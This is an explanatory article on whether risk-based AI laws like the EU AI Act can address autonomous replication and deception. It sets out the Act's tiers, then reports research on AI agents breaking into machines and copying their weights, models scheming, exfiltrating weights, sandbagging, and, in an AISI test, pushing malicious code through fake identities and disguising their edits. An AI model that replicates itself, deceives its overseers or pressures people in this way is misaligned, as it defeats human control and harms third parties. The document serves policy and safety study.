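# Can risk-based AI laws cover autonomous replication and deception?

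## How risk-based AI laws decide what to regulate

Risk-based AI laws impose heavier duties where the risk is greater. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission describes as the first comprehensive AI law in the world. Much of the Act consists of application-based rules, which apply because of what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Some dangerous abilities, however, are not tied to a particular use. A model might copy itself onto machines its developer does not control, or mislead the people who oversee it, whether a customer bought it for hiring or for writing software. It is an open question how well laws built around uses can deal with such abilities.

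Suppose a company builds two products on the same large language model. One ranks job applicants by their CVs. The other is a coding agent that writes, runs and debugs software, with access to the company's servers. The hiring tool is high-risk under the Act, so the company will owe a long list of duties for it. The company will ordinarily owe none of these duties for the coding agent, even though the agent can run commands on other machines and the hiring tool can only produce a ranking.

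Under the EU AI Act, an agent's risk classification depends on the job it does. The AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, advises developers in *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* that a powerful model does not make an agent high-risk on its own. It gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents, which may carry few duties. If someone connects the same agent to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, that is a new use case, and the classification can change.

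### The four tiers

EU legislators banned the practices in the Act's highest risk tier. The European Commission counts nine such practices. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse because of the score.

The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet a set of requirements. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is under product-safety law, if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside check before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes sorting CVs, under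 employment, but not writing software.

Other systems carry only transparency duties. A customer-service chatbot, for instance, must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Everything else is minimal risk, and the Act adds no rules for spam filters, for example. The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU in this tier. The tiers can overlap, since a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine.

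### Intended purpose

The Act places a system in the high-risk tier based on its "intended purpose". The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe this as the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The European Commission explains that this approach follows existing EU product-safety law, where a manufacturer states what a product is for and then has to make it safe for that use.

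Providers might describe their products narrowly to stay out of the high-risk tier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. A coding agent marketed as an assistant for any office task could therefore be classified as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows the product ranking job candidates.

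Under this reading, a system's capabilities matter only for deciding whether one of the listed uses is plausible. An agent's ability to copy itself to another server is not a listed use, so it would not move the agent up a tier however strong it became. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. Others can change the classification later. For example, a business that repurposes a general-purpose system to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the associated duties.

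The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and tied its definition of a "safety component" more closely to purpose. A component now performs a "safety function" only if its provider means it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. However, a component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component under a separate part of the definition. Driver-convenience features and quality-control software unrelated to safety generally fall outside the definition.

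The same regulation also contains a ban that can apply whatever purpose the provider states. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems meant for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers an image generator designed for other purposes if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. EU legislators can evidently write a rule around a behaviour when they have a specific one in mind, although they added in the recitals that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

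### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Before selling the hiring tool, its provider will have to meet the following requirements, as the European Commission summarises them:

- assess the system's risks and reduce them;
- use high-quality datasets, to limit discriminatory results;
- log the system's activity, so that others can trace its results;
- document the system and its purpose in enough detail for authorities to check compliance;
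- give clear information to the organisation that will use it;
- provide for human oversight;
- reach a high level of robustness, cybersecurity and accuracy.

The provider uses a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For some systems, an independent body has to carry out this assessment. The provider also registers the system in an EU database, and repeats the assessment if it substantially changes the system or its purpose. After the sale, the provider has to report serious incidents and correct problems.

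Several of these duties, most clearly logging and human oversight, would be useful against a model that misleads its overseers or tries to leave its developer's machines. But the duties apply as a set to systems classified as high-risk, and the Commission's draft guidelines use a system's intended purpose to judge its compliance as well as to classify it. A provider that has shown its hiring tool to be accurate and fair in hiring has done most of what these rules were written to ensure.

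### Models, systems and who answers for them

The core of a model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. (The Act calls them "learnable parameters".) Weights are files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. This is why developers guard them, and why a model that could move its own weights elsewhere would be a serious matter.

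An AI system is what people use, and it consists of a model, an interface and any other software around them. A chatbot website is a system, and so is the hiring tool. The Act also has a category for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. The large language models behind today's chatbots belong to this category.

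The law divides responsibility in a similar way. In the European Commission's example, a firm that develops a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer. The deployer's duties are lighter. The bank has to follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, monitor its performance, and inform employees and the people the tool helps make decisions about. If the firm built its tool on another company's model, that company is a third party, the model's provider, and may know nothing about the bank or its applicants.

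AI agents fit into this scheme a little awkwardly because the Act has no category for them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems that plan autonomously, call on external tools and carry out chains of actions with reduced human involvement. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, European Commission officials say no separate category is needed. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, so they consider it covered by both the rules for models and the rules for systems, though they call their thinking on agents preliminary. The July 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

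### Capability, propensity and affordance

Researchers who study dangerous behaviour in models distinguish between capability, propensity and affordance, which everyday speech tends to conflate. Capability is what a model can do when it has the means and someone pushes it to do its best. Propensity is what it tends to do without that push, and affordance is what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, a dog is capable of opening a kitchen bin if it can get the lid off when its owner puts a sausage inside and encourages it. Its propensity is how likely it is to open the bin on an ordinary afternoon, when nobody encourages it. Affordance depends on whether there is a bin within reach or a closed kitchen door in the way.

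For the coding agent, the capability might be copying a set of weights to a rented server and running them there. The propensity is how often the agent would attempt this without being told to. Its affordances are the network access, passwords and money that its deployer gives it. Harm generally requires all three, and they can change separately. A deployer can give an agent new passwords in a minute, while its capabilities change mostly when the developer trains a new version.

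Intended purpose is a different kind of fact from any of these. We can't settle any question about the bin by knowing that the owner keeps the dog to herd sheep.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act included the risk tiers. The EU's two legislative bodies, the Council and the Parliament, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. According to the Austrian communications regulator RTR, the three institutions reached political agreement on 9 December 2023. This was about a year after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

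Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers these extra duties address, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The duties depend on the model rather than its use, so they are the same whether a customer uses it to rank applicants or to write code. However, the Act exempts research, development and prototyping before a model or system reaches the market, and a model can already be very capable by then.

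### What applies now

The Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendments changed some of the dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current ones.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
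| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Under the original text, the two sets of high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators postponed them mainly because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that providers would rely on, and because member states were slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance.

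As a result, the duties for models have taken effect before the high-risk duties for uses. In December 2026, the maker of the hiring tool does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. The developer of the underlying model has had its own duties since August 2025 (developers whose models were on the market before then have until August 2027), and the Commission's AI Office can now request documents, evaluate the model, require corrections and impose fines. The gap may last beyond the dates in the table, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and AI components of certain large-scale IT systems set up under EU law must comply by the end of December 2030.

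A trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. In the high-risk tier, the trigger is how an AI system is used. Lawmakers in the EU and several US states have also used, or could use, other triggers: systemic risk, which ties duties to the most advanced models; training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model; capability tests, which measure what a model can do; the size of the company that developed the model; and incidents, where something has already gone wrong.

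## Autonomous replication: what it means and what has been measured

A model replicates autonomously when it obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps the copies running, all without human help. No customer buys a model for this purpose, but developers deliberately give agents most of the skills it requires, such as using a command line, opening accounts and installing software. A coding agent needs most of these skills for its ordinary work.

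The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides the ability into four parts in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute, and persisting there. The model first has to get a copy of its own weights, either by taking them from its developer or, if they are public, by downloading them. It then needs a machine powerful enough to run them, which it might rent or break into. Next it has to move the files, install the software that runs them and get the copy to respond. After that, the copy has to stay running when a payment lapses, the machine restarts or an administrator notices something odd.

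A model has to complete all four parts in sequence, undetected, which is much harder than completing any one of them. If it succeeded at each part 80% of the time, and the parts were independent, it would complete all four about 41% of the time.

Definitions differ slightly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also requires the model to adapt to obstacles. AISI describes self-replication as models creating copies of themselves without an explicit prompt, although it tests models on tasks set by researchers. If a law used AISI's wording, a test that begins with an instruction could never show that a model has the ability. A better definition would cover only capability, meaning what a model can do once it starts, and treat propensity, meaning whether it would start unasked, as a separate question.

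### Neighbouring ideas

Self-exfiltration is a model moving its own weights out of its developer's secure storage. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret, would have to do this before it could replicate. But it has not replicated until something runs the stolen weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can replicate without self-exfiltration.

Copying a weights file produces an identical model, whereas self-improvement changes what a model can do. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) says that an agent that copies its weights file replicates without Darwinian evolution, because the copy is perfect. The paper's experiments study another kind of reproduction, using tiny models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model has to write the code that defines and trains its offspring, as well as the training material,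 which allows for errors and variation.

Ordinary software copying is also different from autonomous replication, because a developer that starts ten thousand copies of a model on its own servers can stop all of them.

A computer worm is the closest parallel to autonomous replication. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, defines a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. A conventional worm relies on the methods its author gave it. An AI worm would carry its weights along or download them again and run the model on each captured machine, and it could work out how to deal with types of device that were new to it. An AI worm is therefore one form of autonomous replication, in which the model gets compute by breaking into machines. A model that copied itself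 onto servers it rented and paid for would also be replicating, possibly without breaking into anything.

### Hard cases

In a study from the safety group Palisade Research, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models in a sandbox (a set of machines isolated from everything else) to break into a second machine and copy a model onto it. If a model does all the steps itself, it demonstrates autonomous replication, because an instruction to start doesn't help it carry out those steps. But this does not show that the model would do the same unasked, and the researchers can still switch everything off. A legislator should treat the result as evidence of capability, which might justify stricter security for that model. Treating it as an incident would mostly penalise the developers who test.

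In some of Palisade's runs, the models did not, strictly speaking, replicate themselves. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers had them install copies of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This distinction offers little reassurance, because installing their own weights would take much the same skills. The closed models lack access to those files, and that access depends on their developers' security.

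**Some agents could replicate without copying model weights.** OpenClaw is an open-source framework for agents that became popular in early 2026. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that each OpenClaw agent is defined by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, and uses a language model that a company runs elsewhere. To replicate, the agent only has to copy those files to another server and start the framework there. The post considers this well within the abilities of current models. For comparison, the largest model that Palisade's agents copied takes up about 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much.

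The model in this case stays where it was, so on a strict reading it has not replicated. According to the post, the harm would probably resemble that of computer viruses: scams, spam and stolen computing time. That could still be expensive. Police from eight countries took down the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. But several companies could intervene, including the server host, the company that handles the agent's payments and, above all, the company that runs the language model. Legislators would do better to put duties on those companies than to broaden the definition of replication. This changes if the agent switches to an open-weight model on its own machine, because no provider can then cut it off.

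**An open-weight model that a person helps to spread.** Thousands of people downloading a model is ordinary copying. But if a criminal instructs an open-weight model to spread and then does nothing more, this is autonomous replication, because the copies need no further human help, even though a person wanted it to happen. Existing frameworks tend to separate cases started by a person from those started by an AI according to motive. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Yet the copies would be just as hard to remove whoever started them. Air and colleagues consider both routes, and note that an AI acting on its own initiative faces extra barriers, such as getting hold of its weights, which a criminal with an open-weight model already has.

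A legislator should worry most about the criminal's worm out of all these cases. Computer-crime laws can punish the criminal if the police find them, but these laws cannot recall the weights or the copies. A law can make a difference only before the developer publishes the weights. In general, legislators should ask whether an identifiable person or company could still switch the copies off.

### Measuring the parts

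AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills needed for replication one at a time. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a failed attempt in the real world might alert someone.

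AISI later published a trend for 11 of the tasks, in which the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and compute, and were weaker at installing themselves on a machine and keeping their access to it. AISI judged that models at the time were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and stressed that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

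These scores describe models that are more than a year old. They are also limited because researchers scored the parts separately and never asked a model to carry out the whole sequence.

### Measuring the whole sequence

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai did test a sequence. In the version of their experiment that Air and colleagues describe, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied itself successfully in 70% of attempts. Critics usually object that the agent had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to, so it did not have to break in, earn money or pass an identity check. Any program with access to the right files can copy them, so much of the achievement was getting the copy to run. The experiment showed that a small public model could do this part reliably, but it did not test whether a model could obtain a machine to copy itself to.

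Air and colleagues also tested the break-in. They gave an agent a single instruction, to get into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. The target ran a web application with one security flaw. The researchers tracked eight steps, from finding the application to receiving an answer from the copy, and counted a run as successful only if the copy answered. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table gives the results for a single break-in and copy.

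| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
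| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The headline figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but it hides how often some models refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Refusals offer limited protection, since rewording the request sometimes got past them, and people can remove safety training from an open-weight model by training it further. The samples are also small. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 65% to 90%.

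The older Claude models usually failed after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights but then failed to get the copy to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly succeeded at both steps. In 2025, AISI had found that installing and running a copy was among the stages where models were weakest. Within about nine months, at least one developer's models had largely overcome this weakness on easy targets.

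The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from machines that earlier copies had set up, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second break-in and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. Combined with the 19% success rate for the first, these rates mean that about one in a thousand tries would produce an unbroken chain of three, although a real worm could try many times. The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain. Starting in Canada with one prompt, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. No human intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

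All of these tests used easy targets. The machines had no monitoring or other layers of defence, and the flawed applications stored login details where real ones rarely do. The agent also knew which machine to attack, and that machine always had the expensive processors (GPUs) that the model needed. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, badly secured machines with GPUs on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the offensive security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, considered the speed of improvement to be the new finding. The absolute success rates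 are a poor guide to how models would perform against a well-run company network, but the rise from 6% to 81% is real progress because every model faced the same easy targets.

### Replication on cheap devices

One reassuring limit on Palisade's result was that replication required GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model could replicate without them, looking at cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could replicate from end to end in simplified tests.

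*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team networked 15 TV boxes, at about $55 each, to run a model with 26 billion parameters. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day, which is very slow for an agent that has to read, plan and correct its mistakes. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers call these results an upper bound because they had left an entry point on the devices without a password, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

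Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator of this kind might take days to double in number. They also project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, with small replicators possible soon after. This projection extrapolates from simplified tests, and real devices may well be harder. If it holds, the shortage of machines with GPUs will no longer be much of a barrier, and there will be no central point at which to shut a replicator down.

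### Where the evidence stands

As of December 2026, models can break into weakly defended machines in a laboratory and create working copies of themselves. The skills needed to break in have kept improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Both models are newer than any in Palisade's table, so the best models could probably beat 81% on the same targets today. However, cyber tasks measure a related skill rather than replication itself.

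Persistence is the least tested part of autonomous replication. No published test has yet included people trying to remove a replicating model, and in Palisade's experiment nobody was searching for the copies. Air and colleagues argue that defenders would be too slow, because each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. But a copy also produces signs that defenders can look for, such as very large file transfers and sudden heavy processor use.

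How often models try to replicate appears to depend heavily on the test set-up. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to late 2025. Air and colleagues cite two experiments on older models with different results. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models attempted to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In both experiments, the researchers created the conditions that triggered the behaviour. The results suggest that models rarely replicate unless they are prompted or strongly pushed to, and that some will replicate under those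 conditions.

### Does loss of control require replication?

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Grey and Segerie think replication could cause a permanent loss of control. Once copies are running on machines around the world, the developer cannot stop them by monitoring its own service or shutting down its own servers. They also argue that natural selection would favor copies that hide better or earn more money. These would crowd out the rest, until the remaining copies were good at surviving and indifferent to human values.

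The evolutionary argument requires copies that differ, but copying a weights file produces identical ones. Variation would have to come from elsewhere, such as copies that train further or rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw-style agents can already rewrite the text files that define them, so the argument applies better to them than to copied weights. The point about shutdown does not depend on evolution and is stronger.

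Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, argue that loss of control depends on where people deploy a model, the affordances they give it and the actions they authorise it to take, as well as on its abilities. In their account, society becomes vulnerable when advanced systems have, or can get, enough of all of these to cause a loss of control, which either misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger. On this view, a model that runs part of a power grid with wide permissions could do enormous damage without copying itself.

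Much of the disagreement is over whether loss of control has to be permanent. Stix and colleagues compared existing definitions and found that they differ on this point. A 2025 US Senate bill counts a system that subverts shutdown mechanisms or operates beyond its intended scope, whether or not people later regain control. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by AI safety experts, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Under the bill's broader definition, replication is plainly unnecessary for loss of control. Under the narrower one, it matters much more, because a model confined to one data centre can be shut down, even if people are slow or reluctant to do it. Replication still isn't strictly necessary, because a model might be so useful, or so good at misleading its operators, that nobody ever shuts it down.

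Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from treating autonomous replication by itself as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company adds safeguards, originally made replication a reason for a stricter level of protection. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for that level in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. Both companies made these changes while models were getting much better at replication. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists self-replication among the things developers should consider.

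There is a reasonable case for assessing combinations of abilities rather than replication alone. The Qwen model that copied itself across three continents has 27 billion parameters and fits on a single processor, which is why it could spread so easily, but it is far from the most capable model. The most capable models may need specialised hardware, and their developers guard the weights. *Personality self-replicators* assumes that any model able to copy its weights would be advanced enough to pose a real risk of takeover. Palisade's results from a few months later count against this, since such a small model can evidently copy its own weights. Replication by itself might therefore amount to an unusually adaptable computer virus.

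Autonomous replication becomes much more serious in a model that can also break into well-defended systems, support itself financially and hide what it is doing. Grey and Segerie similarly think deception is more dangerous in a model that can plan ahead or tell when people are testing it. A law triggered only by replication would cover some small models that pose a limited threat, and could miss a large one that stays on its developer's servers and misleads the people in charge of it.

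## Deception by AI systems: what counts and what has been observed

The glossary in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including to evade oversight. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other experts drew up the chapter. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

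### What the definition requires

The definition does not mention intent. This differs from everyday speech, in which someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith is mistaken rather than deceptive. In their research survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) also leave out intent and consider only the effects of a model's output. They call an output deceptive when someone forms a belief that differs from the model's own and acts reasonably on it, and that action benefits or could benefit the model.

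The requirement of a benefit makes this definition narrower than the EU's. Applying the definition also involves some of the psychology the survey was meant to avoid, because researchers have to establish what the model itself believes. They can look for clues in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, or ask it the same question in a different setting. The EU definition avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether people's beliefs match the facts.

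"Others" could be anyone, including a user, developer, regulator or stranger. Chen and colleagues also include other AI systems, which matters because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work. If a monitoring model marks a harmful action as safe, the people who rely on it will believe something false, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether the model itself has beliefs.

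"Systematically" is the hardest word to apply. It could mean that a model misleads people in a large share of similar situations, or only that the false beliefs in a particular case are not accidental. On the first reading, a model that lied at length to one person would not legally count as having deceived anyone until someone showed that it often misleads people in similar situations. The second reading is sensible for reporting and investigation, where one serious episode should be enough, but conclusions about a model's propensity to deceive should require repeated trials.

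### Errors, persuasion and role-play

Taken literally, the EU definition covers some behaviour that few people would call deception. A model that learned an out-of-date tax rule in training and repeats it to every user systematically produces false beliefs, but it is only mistaken. Hallucination, in which a model makes up content such as a nonexistent court case, is a similar problem. Chen and colleagues exclude hallucination because the model gains nothing from it. They add that hallucination reflects a lack of ability, whereas deception often appears as models become more capable. Better training data can reduce hallucination but would do little about a model that has the right information and states something else.

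A practical way to tell deception from error is to check whether the model's answer changes with the circumstances. A model that has learned a tax rule incorrectly will give the wrong rule to everyone, including its developer. If it states the rule correctly when asked directly and misstates it only when the truth would interfere with its task, error is an unlikely explanation.

Persuasion, like deception, changes beliefs, but a model can persuade people with true statements and good arguments. Manipulation exploits a weakness, such as loneliness or time pressure, and need not involve a falsehood. A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty about logging off is manipulating that user, perhaps without deceiving them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, is closer to deception because it predictably confirms people's mistakes.

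A user who asks a model to play a lying suspect in a detective game knows the model is playing a role, so the model does not deceive that user. When a fraudster has a model pose as a bank employee, the victim ends up with a false belief, but the fraudster chose the lie, and prosecutors can charge the fraudster. Cases in which nobody asked the model to mislead anyone are harder for AI law.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test, is deception aimed at the tester. A low score does not prove sandbagging, since the tester may have written a poor prompt.

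### Deceiving users and deceiving developers

Existing law already offers substantial protection when a chatbot misleads its users. EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices, whether or not the trader meant to mislead. The AI Act adds a disclosure duty for chatbots and a ban on certain manipulative techniques. This kind of deception is also fairly easy to investigate, because users can complain and outsiders can ask the chatbot the same questions. In June 2026, AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask (*Updates on AISI's work*).

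A model that deceives its developer poses a different problem, because regulators get most of their information from developers. Under the Code of Practice, a developer assesses its model's risks using evaluations, monitoring after release and information about serious incidents, and tells the Commission's AI Office what measures it has taken. If the model behaves well only when it expects a check, the developer will in good faith send the AI Office a misleading report, which the office has no obvious reason to doubt. The provider of a hiring tool could have the same problem when testing the tool for fairness.

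Developers have already seen models try to mislead them in training. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about how to hide its actions from an automated grader but did not record this reasoning in its scratchpad, where it was supposed to work. Anthropic discovered and published this behaviour, which a regulator would probably not have found alone. It also reported that nearly all of the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model was much improved.

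Test scores can also overstate a model's capabilities if the model cheats without being noticed. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating is less dangerous than sandbagging, but it still leaves the tester with a false belief.

### Early experiments

Before 2026, most of the evidence came from experiments designed to draw out deception. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) describes tests by Apollo Research on six models. The researchers gave each model a goal, and during the task it came across information showing, for example, that its developers wanted something else. Five of the six schemed in at least one scenario, for instance by disabling oversight or deliberately doing worse work. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterwards, it kept up its deception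 in more than 85% of its answers. However, the researchers had often told the models to pursue their goal at all costs, so the experiment is better evidence that models can scheme than that they tend to.

Apollo Research and OpenAI then tried to reduce this behaviour through training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

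Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but researchers have found problems in newer ones too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material. Sceptics could still object that the situations were staged and put no real person at risk.

### The July 2026 test incident

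This objection became harder to defend in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been running a hacking challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff wanted to see what the models could do at their best, so they had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

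AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

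In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the permitted means and turned to an unrelated public software project. It submitted malicious code disguised as an ordinary contribution and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. After someone publicly warned about the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it told a real maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again.

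The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, AISI's faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But in others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still took unsanctioned actions.

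Whether this meets the EU definition depends partly on whether a failed lie counts, since the definition refers to behaviour that produces false beliefs and the maintainer was not fooled about the code. A law should cover attempts as well as successful lies. Otherwise it would exclude the incident in which AISI saw deception most clearly, just because a careful person happened to be reviewing the code.

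Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Anthropic thought the model had departed somewhat less from its task in the AISI case, because it had tried permitted methods first.

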